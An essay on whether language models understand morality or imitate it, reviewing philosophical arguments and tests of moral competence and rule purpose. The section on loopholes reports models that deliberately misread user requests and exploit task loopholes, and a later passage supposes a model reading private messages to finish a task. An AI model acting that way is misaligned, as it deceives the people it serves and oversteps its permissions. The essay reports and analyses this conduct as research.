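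By definition, the moral zombie does everything that a person with Hills's six abilities would do. It can explain why it stepped off the woman's foot and why a physiotherapist may press on the same foot. If it still lacks moral understanding, Hills's list of abilities is incomplete.

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. They can presumably understand why stamping on someone's foot is wrong, because they know that people cry out, limp and try to stop it happening again. Véliz can reply that they have felt other bad things, such as nausea and loneliness, and can work out the rest from those. That is fair, but, as with the anthropologist, it means no human case could test premise 1.

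The premise is also less convincing for wrongs that don't hurt. Someone who secretly reads his flatmate's diary, or slips a few extra votes into a ballot box, may cause no pain. We explain why these acts are wrong by appealing to privacy and equal votes, and it isn't clear that someone must have felt pain to understand that explanation. A being with no experiences would probably miss part of what is wrong with cruelty, but much less of what is wrong with rigging an election. Moral understanding comes in degrees, so a lack of consciousness may limit it without ruling it out.

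Some of Véliz's supporting arguments fit language models less well than the software she had in mind in 2021. She writes that one can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. She also expects rules to fail in unforeseen cases. For example, a program that avoids making people cry would object to vaccinating children unless somebody had added an exception. Nobody writes such exceptions for a language model, yet it can explain why a nurse who makes a child cry by vaccinating them does nothing wrong. Users also often change a chatbot's answer by giving it a reason. Véliz could reply that the reason is just another instruction to the chatbot because nothing matters to it, but she would then be relying on the argument about feeling again.

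She also warns that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the companies that build harmful ones escape blame. That risk is a good reason to keep blaming the companies, but it is not evidence about what the algorithms understand.

### Motivation

Véliz agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally, and that feeling has to supply the motive. Many philosophers also think that a person who judges an act to be wrong must be at least slightly inclined to avoid it. The standard counterexample is the amoralist, who sees that an act is wrong but doesn't care.

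In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need, then raise the price enormously. He can explain that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the medicine, but he thinks "So what" and does it anyway.

The amoralist seems to have all six of Hills's abilities, but Dishaw argues that his moral understanding is defective as well as his motives. A weak-willed manager concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, then raises it because he can't resist the money. The amoralist never reaches that conclusion. He can reason back from the wrongness of the price rise to why it is wrong, but not forward to what he should do.

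Defenders of Hills could say that the amoralist doesn't understand why the price rise is wrong either, because he doesn't know what wrongness is. Dishaw thinks this sets too high a standard for understanding. Suppose Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people. Alice can understand why Zoe chose it even if Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors, because that fact played no part in the choice. In the same way, the amoralist misses something about wrongness in general, but what he misses isn't part of what makes this price rise wrong.

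Dishaw's distinction separates two things that critics might mean by motivation. The case of the weak-willed manager suggests that someone can understand morality fully and still not be moved enough to act well. The case of the amoralist suggests that moral understanding includes treating wrongness as a reason when deciding what to do. A language model that sets prices could meet this requirement if it rejected a price rise because the rise was wrong. Véliz would answer that nothing can count as a reason for a system that doesn't care about anything, so on her view this requirement also depends on feeling.

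Real people may resemble either manager. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with high levels of these traits make different moral choices from others but similar moral judgments. This doesn't show which manager they resemble, because a person could choose differently either because he doesn't treat an act's wrongness as a reason against it or because he does but ignores that reason.

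Dishaw gives another case relevant to assessing language models. Anna is a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, and if she doesn't, she will have to lie to them. She thinks it over carefully and decides to lie. Suppose this is the wrong decision. On Hills's account, Anna can't even partly understand why lying is right, because it isn't. Yet she saw both relevant considerations and gave each some weight. Her colleague Xavier has the same choice but gives no weight to his parents' worry. He seems to understand less than she does, even if he happens to choose correctly. A chatbot that gives the wrong verdict in a hard case may therefore still understand a good deal about it.

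### Practical wisdom

Aristotle thought that virtue requires practical wisdom, which is good judgement about what to do in a particular situation. Hills accepts this, and says that a virtuous person uses her own moral understanding to decide what to do. Critics can argue conversely that nobody fully understands morality without being wise.

In *Virtuous AI*, Tabaczek (2024) draws on Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to consider whether AI could have virtues. On a minimal definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition that makes one of its owner's powers work better. AI might meet this definition, and Tabaczek gives the example of a text-correcting program that begins to handle words outside its dictionary.

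Aquinas requires much more. He holds that sound reasoning depends on an intuitive grasp of first principles, such as that one should pursue good and avoid evil. This grasp in turn depends on wisdom about the highest causes, and ultimately God. In his view, moral virtues also involve emotions. Tabaczek concludes that AI is highly unlikely to have properly human virtues. He allows that AI without consciousness might have some kind of virtue, but questions whether people should describe it in terms meant for humans.

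The hedge fund manager fails to apply the principle that one should avoid evil, so on this point Aquinas and Dishaw require nearly the same thing. The requirement of emotion is less certain. Tabaczek notes that one could also call an angel virtuous, and Aquinas thought that angels have no bodily passions. If both are right, emotions are necessary for human virtue but not for every kind of virtue. Tabaczek also bases his conclusion partly on what sort of thing an AI is, which a different training objective wouldn't change.

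A marriage counsellor might give excellent advice but have wrecked three marriages of her own. She lacks practical wisdom, at least at home, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand what her clients are doing wrong. An Aristotelian might reply that her clients tell her which events mattered, while at home she has to notice them herself and doesn't. This is a good point, and it applies to chatbots too. A user who asks whether it was wrong to break his promise to drive his sister to an exam has already picked out the promise from everything else that happened that morning.

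Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, argues that AI can behave morally without being a moral agent. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), she starts from an old objection to Kant, that his principles ignore context. A principle of keeping promises seems to require keeping even a promise made under duress. Kant's defenders answer that people apply his principles with practical judgement. Sanwoolu thinks that AI systems lack practical judgement, but that transformers can do a similar job because their design makes them sensitive to context. She compares these systems to children, who imitate honest adults before they become moral agents.

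Her proposal concerns moral performance, meaning morally acceptable outputs, and may well achieve it. But transformers are sensitive to all kinds of context, including spelling and tone, so their design doesn't ensure that they give the threat behind a promise its proper weight. The comparison with children also settles less than her argument needs. Children start by imitating and later come to understand, so learning by imitation doesn't show that a system only imitates.

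### Accountability

Véliz also holds that moral agents must be accountable, meaning that others can ask them to justify what they did and can blame them for it. She describes algorithms that target poor and vulnerable people with advertisements for expensive, nearly worthless degrees. The algorithms don't wonder whether this is right, and the victims would seek compensation from the people behind the algorithms. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom.

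The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders count an agent as accountable for any moral good or evil of which it is the source. In their view, responsibility requires intentions but accountability does not. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as someone who can properly be praised or blamed. Véliz seems right about what people usually mean by accountability, since they expect accountable people to be able to answer for their actions.

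Someone can understand morality without being fully accountable. A kleptomaniac may know exactly why it is wrong to steal from her friends, and explain it better than most people could, yet deserve little blame because she can't stop. Accountability seems to depend on understanding, not the other way around. Some philosophers want to excuse psychopaths because they think psychopaths don't understand morality, so they must decide what psychopaths understand before deciding whether to blame them.

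Children probably acquire moral understanding partly by having to explain their actions, as when a father asks his son to explain what he is doing to the cat. Critics could argue that moral understanding has to be acquired this way, but the fact that children learn like this doesn't show that nobody could learn the same reasons in another way.

### What training for text affects

Optimising for text matters most for the abilities on Hills's list, and has little to do with consciousness or accountability.

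| Requirement | Does optimising for text bear on it? | Could behaviour show that a model meets it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining and applying moral reasons | Yes. The text is full of reasons, but training may reward shortcuts | To a large extent, if the model handles altered cases that it can't have copied |
| Feeling for others | Perhaps indirectly. A model can learn to describe sympathy without having any | No, because it could write the same sympathetic words either way |
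| Consciousness | Not in any way that Véliz's argument depends on | No, because a moral zombie would behave exactly like a person |
| Motivation, as treating wrongness as a reason | Yes. The text includes people who do this and people who don't, and later tuning can favour either | Partly, through what the model decides when doing wrong would help with its task |
| Motivation, as caring about what is wrong | Only if caring doesn't require feeling | Not if caring requires feeling |
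| Practical wisdom | Partly. The text has many examples of good judgement, but the writer has usually picked out what matters | Partly, if the model notices what matters without a hint. Not if wisdom requires emotion |
| Accountability | No. It depends on whether the model can answer for its acts and whether blame could mean anything to it | Only in part, because giving good justifications isn't enough to make blame appropriate |

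## How to tell understanding from imitation

Good answers to moral questions aren't enough to show that a language model understands morality. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate 464 scenarios that ranged from yelling at a waiter to harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. But psychologists had already used these scenarios in published studies, and a model that had only learned what people usually say about yelling at waiters could score as well as one that knew why it was wrong.

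### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme imitator, a machine that converses by looking up stored conversations. Two people typing for an hour could produce only finitely many conversations, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and stores in the machine those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After you reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

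If you asked this machine about Dan's broken promise to his sister, then changed the facts and asked for reasons, it would do as well as Aunt Bertha. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every good pun it makes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't require the process to be human, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their brains solved problems by quite different methods.

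McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that nobody has to write the conversations in Block's table by hand. If a program could work like a human mind, programmers could in principle convert it into the table automatically, much as they rewrite software to make it faster. McDermott argues that the table would then have whatever mental states the original program had. That is hard to accept, since one could also say that the thinking happened while the table was being compiled. But he is right to complain that people take Block to have shown that there is always some easy trick for faking intelligence, because the table would take enormous resources to produce.

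Block estimates the number of possible conversations himself. English has roughly 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a language model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers could not store them all, so no real model could be Block's machine. His argument doesn't require a real one, because he wanted to refute a definition of intelligence, and a single imaginary counterexample can do that. But the size limit matters to anyone who tests real models, because a model that keeps answering new questions well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

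Block also mentions a more modest machine. People misread questions, ramble and get bored, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small store of conversations and some tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. If you told ELIZA that your father was afraid of everybody, it picked out the word "father" and displayed a question about what else came to mind when you thought of him. A language model that imitated moral understanding would presumably resemble this machine. It would have absorbed the famous cases and the commentary on them, and would use shortcuts for everything else.

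### The Nature roadmap

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities (*Nature*, February 2026), is based on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance requires only morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence requires the model to produce them based on morally relevant considerations (*UAB Reporter*, 2026). Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example if hospitals used one to help allocate organs.

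One obstacle to testing for moral competence is the facsimile problem. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) write in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that nothing about the design of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the moral reasoning the answer seems to express. May distinguishes this from the claim that language models cannot have moral competence. He doesn't believe that current systems have it, but he says that future ones might.

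Other writers describe the imitation of moral understanding differently. Freire and colleagues contrast reasoning about a problem with reproducing patterns from the training data, whereas *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a model that imitates the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. Answers can be very stable without any reasoning behind them, as when someone recites a catechism learned by heart.

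Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations interact in a moral case, while others that look similar are irrelevant. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding her surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model has to distinguish changes that matter morally from changes that don't.

The last obstacle is pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and professions, so testers can't always mark responses against a single answer key. Freire and colleagues add that the same model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may not have a settled outlook of its own. Haas and colleagues suggest that it may take an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures, and they don't think a clever test can solve the problem.

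For the facsimile problem they recommend adversarial tests, new questions designed so that an imitator's most likely guess is wrong. Their example is a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. The son would be raising his own half-brother or half-sister, which sounds like incest, although no relatives have sex. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press summary, if a model rejects the arrangement solely as incest, the roadmap treats it as probably matching patterns. A thoughtful person might object for other reasons, such as the pressure on the son or what the family would tell the child, so testers have to mark the reason as well as the verdict.

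*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, turns the example into two contrasting versions. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic and everyone consents. Most people will judge these differently, but the versions differ in sex, secrecy and consent at once, and a model could get both right by reacting to the word "hide". Changing one fact at a time would be more informative.

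Haas and colleagues also want testers to repeat questions in different formats. They cite a case in which models gave different and even opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Another proposal is to ask a model to reason by the standards of medical ethics in one case and by military rules of engagement in another. Success would show that the model can follow the reasons within a code, but not that it sees anything right in either code.

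### How much a passed test counts for

How far a good answer should change anyone's mind depends on how likely an imitator was to give it too. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a model with understanding passes ÷ chance that an imitator passes)

The figures below are invented. The new test is a minimal pair, two versions of a case that differ in a single fact. A model passes only if it judges both correctly.

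| Test (invented figures) | Models with understanding that pass | Imitators that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A famous dilemma | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| A new minimal pair | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |

Suppose you initially think there is a 20% chance that a model understands promises. If it passes the famous dilemma, the chance rises to about 22%. If it passes the minimal pair instead, the chance rises to 50%, even though the pair is also harder for a model that does understand. Failing the famous dilemma is more informative than passing it, and would lower the chance to about 11%.

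Testing a model on twelve famous dilemmas adds very little to testing it on one, because an imitator that passes the first by having absorbed the commentary will probably pass the other eleven for the same reason. The dozen would do as well as one minimal pair only if each dilemma gave an imitator an independent chance to fail, since 1.125 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 4.1. Minimal pairs have this weakness too if a tester writes fifty of them from one template.

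Tests also become less informative once their answers are published. The sperm-donation case has now appeared in *Nature*, in the press and in a Stanford course, so developers may well train later models on text that explains the right answer. If the share of imitators that pass rises from 20% to 80%, the same as for models that understand, a pass no longer changes the odds that a model understands.

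Someone who accepts the exclusion claim starts with odds of zero, and zero multiplied by four is still zero, so no test result will change their mind. That is reasonable if they have a sound argument for the claim, but they can't then cite a model's failures as evidence while dismissing its successes.

### What to look for

The calculation explains why unseen cases matter so much. A case counts as new only if the closest familiar cases suggest the wrong answer, so changing Dan to Priya and the exam to a job interview isn't enough. Ideally, testers should write it after the developers have finished training the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticize existing tests for relying too much on ready-made scenarios that point out the morally important features, and for rarely checking whether a model notices that it needs more information.

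Answers should also change when a relevant fact changes. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the scenarios that GPT-3.5 had done well on, sometimes by a single letter. In one, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean wrong, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. When someone closed a lift door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, the model still rated the act as very wrong. These results don't carry over to every model, and Schröder and colleagues found that models differed substantially on new items. But they show that a correlation of 0.95 on familiar wording can be weak evidence of understanding.

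A model's moral judgement should stay the same when a question changes only in morally irrelevant ways. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. Testers also need to check that the judgement changes when a morally relevant detail does, because a model that condemns everything would pass the first test, and one that answers at random would sometimes pass the second.

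A model's explanations should predict its later answers. If a chatbot says Dan was wrong to stay in bed because his sister was relying on him for a lift, it should no longer object once she has arranged another one. If it still condemns him, and can't point to anything else that makes staying in bed wrong, its explanation probably didn't produce the verdict. Few researchers check this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements. According to *Position* (2026), they also found that evaluations that do look at justifications don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

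Henselmans and colleagues try to test a model's explanations by questioning them. They identify the type of argument the model has used, such as an argument from consequences, and ask it the standard critical questions for that type. They use two language models as judges, which gives some protection against a lenient one, but both are also among the nine models tested. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning they could examine used one type of argument to reach its verdict and another to justify it. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a human judge may decide a case on its consequences and then justify the ruling by precedent. But it makes the justification a worse guide to what the model will say next.

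Cross-examination also rewards eloquence. A good barrister can defend a verdict she doesn't believe, and Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that leading models are more persuasive than prepared human debaters. So predicting how a model will answer a new case is probably a better test of understanding than asking it to defend an earlier answer.

Block's machine differs from Aunt Bertha only in how it produces its replies, so the most direct answer to his point is evidence from inside a model. Researchers would have to edit the internal state that represents the relevant consideration and see the verdict change, as with the Othello model. Henselmans and colleagues think that current methods can trace some causal links in smaller models but can't yet confirm that a verdict depends on the morally relevant considerations.

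A model's conduct should also match its answers. Suppose a model says that reading other people's private messages is wrong, then reads them when that would help it finish a task. This counts against the model, but it's ambiguous evidence about understanding, because the model might be like Dishaw's weak-willed manager, who knew what was right but didn't do it.

An imitator could pass any one of these tests, but it is much harder to imagine one that passes them all, including the test of its internal states. Such a model would not be an imitator by Haas and colleagues' definition, because the morally relevant considerations would be producing its answers.

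### What no such test can reach

Freire and colleagues point out that some people reserve moral competence for agents capable of concern for others, motivation and responsibility, and that current models don't have it in this strong sense. If concern requires consciousness, none of the evidence above can settle whether a model has it. Véliz's moral zombie would pass every test as often as a person would, including tests of its internal states, so a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is conscious rather than a zombie. The dispute then has to be about whether understanding requires consciousness and which physical systems are conscious.

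The question of whether a model has purposes of its own raises a slightly different difficulty. Whether anything is at stake for a model depends on facts about how it exists and what can harm it. People can investigate some of those facts, but they won't learn them from the model's answers about Dan.

de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, built and trained a small neural network inside a strategy game, and proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation. So one could in principle run a chatbot on it, and people might describe the same replies quite differently if villagers and soldiers on a screen were producing them. This is Searle's system of water pipes again, and it is no more decisive than the original, since the fact that a medium looks silly doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. De Wynter doesn't argue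 that it does. He recommends that researchers state what they will measure before they start, and that they don't begin by assuming human-like attributes. That is good advice for critics and enthusiasts alike.

### Whether people would pass

A student in Moore and Gottlieb's course asked whether humans could prove their moral competence by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models. They couldn't if the standard is perfection, because people misread questions and lose interest, as Block noted, and psychologists designed many of the older moral tests to expose human biases.

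People also sometimes ignore a change that seems relevant. One of Schröder and colleagues' scenarios praises someone who drives an hour out of their way to take a friend to work. Changing the hour to one second barely moved people's average rating, from 3.14 to 3.01. Perhaps they valued the lift more than the sacrifice, or perhaps they read too quickly. We wouldn't conclude from this that they don't understand kindness. A fair test would give people and models the same cases and compare how often each makes mistakes.

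Even then, the same mistake can justify different conclusions. Suppose you are 99% sure that your neighbour understands promises, because you have known her for years and she has kept and broken a few. If she fails the minimal pair in the table, you should still be about 96% sure. If you were 20% sure that a model understands promises, the same failure should leave you about 6% sure. This difference is fair as long as the starting figures rest on evidence. But a critic who attributes the neighbour's failures to tiredness should also be willing to attribute some of a model's failures to the format of the question, if the model gets the same case right when asked in another way.

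## Experiments on rules whose wording and purpose conflict

Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A blind man's guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot breaks its purpose but not its wording. Someone who knows only the wording will object to the guide dog and let in the parrot, but someone who understands the purpose will doubt both decisions. Cases like these are the most direct test yet of whether a language model understands what something is for, as opposed to whether it has a function or ends of its own.

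Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used such cases in five experiments on 13 models. For each rule they had an old set of cases, from a 2023 study of how people apply rules, and a new set that they wrote to match it:

| Breaks the wording? | Breaks the purpose? | Old case | New case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
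| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings his guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | Bill brings his naughty monkey | Paula brings her squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend |

The other rules banned vehicles from a park, shoes from a home and the shooting of wild animals.

### Old cases and new ones

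Earlier studies had found that models judge the old cases much as people do, but those cases were online, so the models might have learned them in training. The models' training data ended by May 2024, before the new cases for Study 1A went online. The researchers gave 115 people either the 16 old cases or the 16 new ones and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the person broke the rule. They also ran GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus 240 times each.

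Wording and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by all four models. In the old cases, violating a rule's wording raised people's ratings by 3.1 points on average and the models' by 3.1 to 4.2, while violating its purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6. In the new cases, the effect of wording fell to 2.8 points for people and 2.6 to 3.5 for the models, but the effect of purpose on the models rose to between 2.4 and 3.2. If the models had merely absorbed the old cases, they should have become less sensitive to purpose when the cases changed.

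Nunes and colleagues had predicted that people and models would treat the two sets alike. They find it striking that both shifted away from the wording, and suggest that the models picked up a subtle difference that the researchers had missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the shift in people was tiny, accounting for less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings. The models also learned from much the same text, so they may tend to shift together, in which case they had about an even chance of shifting in the same direction as people.

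Study 1B checked whether the results depended on how the researchers asked the question. It used four newer and smaller models (Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and four versions of the opening instructions. It also ran the rating scale in both directions, to detect any model that tended to answer 6 or 7 regardless of the case. These changes altered the ratings, but wording and purpose still affected every model under every version. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91. The match was closer for the new cases than for the old ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models had memorised the old ones, although the new cases were also online by then.

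### Telling a model to hurry

In the 2023 study, people who had to answer within 4 seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and less to its wording, than people who had to wait 15 seconds. A model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computing whether it is told to hurry or to wait. Nunes and colleagues therefore argue that a model with a real grasp of rules should ignore such instructions, while one that has memorised human results should copy the human pattern.

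In Study 2A, the reminder affected Gemini and Claude but not GPT-4o or Llama. When told to wait, Gemini and Claude were more likely to find a violation in cases that broke only the rule's wording, as people are (70% against 54% for Gemini, and 98% against 89% for Claude). But in cases that broke only the rule's purpose, Gemini's answers barely changed and Claude's moved in the opposite direction from people's. In Study 2B, the reminder affected all four smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to wait. Unlike the effects of wording and purpose, the effects of the reminder depended heavily on the exact instructions.

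Nunes and colleagues admit that the human-like reactions could come from memorisation. The model could also have been imitating a hurried participant, since some of the instructions told it that it was taking part in a study. How a model reacts to the reminder is therefore poor evidence about whether it understands the rule.

The human figures from the 2023 study are useful for another reason. They show how closely a model could match people while ignoring purpose altogether. When people had to hurry, breaking the wording raised the share who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points, and breaking the purpose raised it by about 39. If one leaves aside differences between the rules, a model that looked only at the wording would correlate with people's averages at

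48 ÷ √(48² + 39²) ≈ 0.78

For people who had to wait, the effects were about 66 and 24 points, and the same calculation gives 0.94. So a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show much by itself. The separate effect of purpose is much better evidence, and all 13 models showed it.

Study 3 went beyond telling models to think for longer by using the effort setting in many recent models, which controls how much reasoning they write before answering. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 60 times each at low, medium and high effort. Wording and purpose mattered throughout, and three models showed no detectable change across effort levels. GPT-OSS 120B found more violations at low effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave wording somewhat less weight as effort rose.

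Nunes and colleagues take this stability as a sign of fluency, since people who have mastered a concept don't need to work through it step by step. But a model that relied on a quick shortcut would also gain nothing from extra thinking. The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, which tended to discuss the wording even where only the purpose was at stake, and seldom mentioned the purpose. If that holds more widely, these models' explanations don't reliably show what drives their verdicts.

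### When the question gives the purpose away

An important limit of all five experiments is that the text tells the model what the rule is for, so they test whether a model gives weight to a purpose more than whether it can find one. The new restaurant case mentions "noisy" pets and then a "squawking" parrot, so a model could do well by checking whether the animal is a dog and whether it sounds loud. A parrot that squawks after the last customer has gone home would be a harder test, because it fits the words of the purpose but disturbs nobody. The guide dog is also a well-known exception that many notices mention.

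The models' ratings also varied less than people's. In Study 1A, the typical spread was 0.57 to 0.70 points for the models and 1.16 for people, even though the researchers had adjusted the randomness of each model's answers to match the human spread as closely as they could. Running one model 240 times is more like asking one person 240 times than asking 240 different people.

Agreeing with people also doesn't make a model right. Lawyers have argued for generations about whether a rule's wording or its purpose should take priority. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models follow ordinary people's intuitions about legal questions more closely than they follow legal doctrine, so a judge who consulted one might learn what most people think and still get the law wrong.

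### Loopholes and car washes

People rarely state the purpose of what they say. A father tells his daughter to stop kicking a ball indoors, so she starts throwing it. She has obeyed his words, though she knows what he wanted. Murthy and colleagues found in 2023 that models were about as good as people at distinguishing such a loophole from plain disobedience.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested whether models would use loopholes themselves. It found that models whose instructions conflicted with a user's ambiguous request would "selectively misunderstand" the request in favour of their instructions. Models also sometimes exploit loopholes in tasks that developers give them. This behaviour is bad conduct but fairly good evidence of comprehension, because a model has to see both readings of a request to misread it on purpose. However, a model might also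 arrive at the convenient reading without noticing the other.

A question that spread online in February 2026 was a simpler test. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Most chatbots said to walk, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that "drive" isn't proof of understanding either, because a model might say it to anyone who mentions a car wash, even someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of cases in which a tiny edit reverses the sensible answer. In one pair the edit turns a couch, which is too heavy to carry, into a lamp. They scored each model like this:

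score = how often it picks the more demanding option when that option is necessary − how often it picks it when it isn't

A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because the researchers also used their ratings to select the cases. Ten models scored between 0.41 (Llama 4 Scout) and 0.88 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), and nine of them fell below the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but it imposed an imaginary one 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the raters. Cases like the car wash remained the hardest. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

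Li and colleagues also measured how seven open models' preferences between walking and driving changed as the car wash moved from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. The distance should make no difference to a model that fully understands what a car wash is for. But all seven favoured walking less as the distance grew, much as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. The car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving, which means the models added the purpose of the trip to their other considerations.

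Adding up considerations is reasonable in the restaurant case, because a slight breach of the rule's purpose may matter less than a flagrant breach of its wording. It is a mistake in the car wash case, because the car has to be there to be washed, however short the distance. The experiments on rules can't distinguish a model that recognizes this difference from one that adds up considerations everywhere.

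*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that contain an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that had already fooled a model, so this figure doesn't indicate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. More tellingly, models that fell into a trap could often state the relevant fact when asked about it separately. A model that can state that a slotted spoon leaks, but doesn't use this when planning the task, has at best a partial grasp of what a spoon can do.

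### What else a saucepan is good for

Early language models were bad at judging what an object could be used for. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) describes a test by Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones in which a man wants to fan some coals and grabs either a rock or a newspaper. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 all struggled to tell which made sense, although GPT-3 did best. Glenberg thinks people get this right by simulating the action with their senses and muscles, while models can use only the patterns in text.

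Later models did much better on a harder test. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) gave people and models 20 tasks to do without the usual tool. Two of the four options were objects associated with the tool that wouldn't work, so word associations favored a wrong answer. For carrying water without a glass, for example, the options were a plate, a fork, a swimming cap and something irrelevant. GPT-3.5 chose the cap only 10% of the time, and gave as a reason against it in one answer that it "is designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". GPT-4o chose the cap every time and explained that one could turn it upside down.

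Overall, GPT-4o scored 85% when the researchers asked it to assess each option in turn, and people scored 86%. GPT-3.5 scored far lower. With nine options instead of four, people scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 71%. Both models did very badly at working out how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, while 80% of people correctly chose a ruler. Perhaps you need to have handled a ruler to know that it can cut a cucumber. But the results as a whole count against the idea that only a creature with a body can work out new uses for things. They don't show that text alone is enough, because GPT-4o was also trained on images.

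A model that knows an object's name may simply remember how people use the object, so *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hid the name. The model could ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about properties such as material and shape, then had to pick the object's use from a list of eight. Five people averaged 64% on a sample of the games. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46%, and GPT-5 scored 36%. When the researchers gave the name in a sample of the same games, models scored between 55% and 76%.

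This supports the critics' suspicion that models rely on remembered pairs of objects and uses. However, an object's name carries more information than a handful of yes-or-no answers, so it should help any player. The game also tests how well a player asks questions, and the models' questions stopped narrowing the options after about the fifth. A model could know what makes an object good for piercing and still lose because it asked about the wrong properties.

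In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve problems with unlikely objects and to identify which part and property of the object made the solution work. For instance, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is hard and sharp. Models often picked a workable object but got the part or the mechanism wrong, and success fell by more than 60% when they had to get these right as well. An automated process produced the reference answers, so a model may have lost marks for a different method that would also have worked. Still, choosing the key without knowing why it can open the box is a bit like giving the right moral verdict without the reason.

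### Is a trampoline landscaping?

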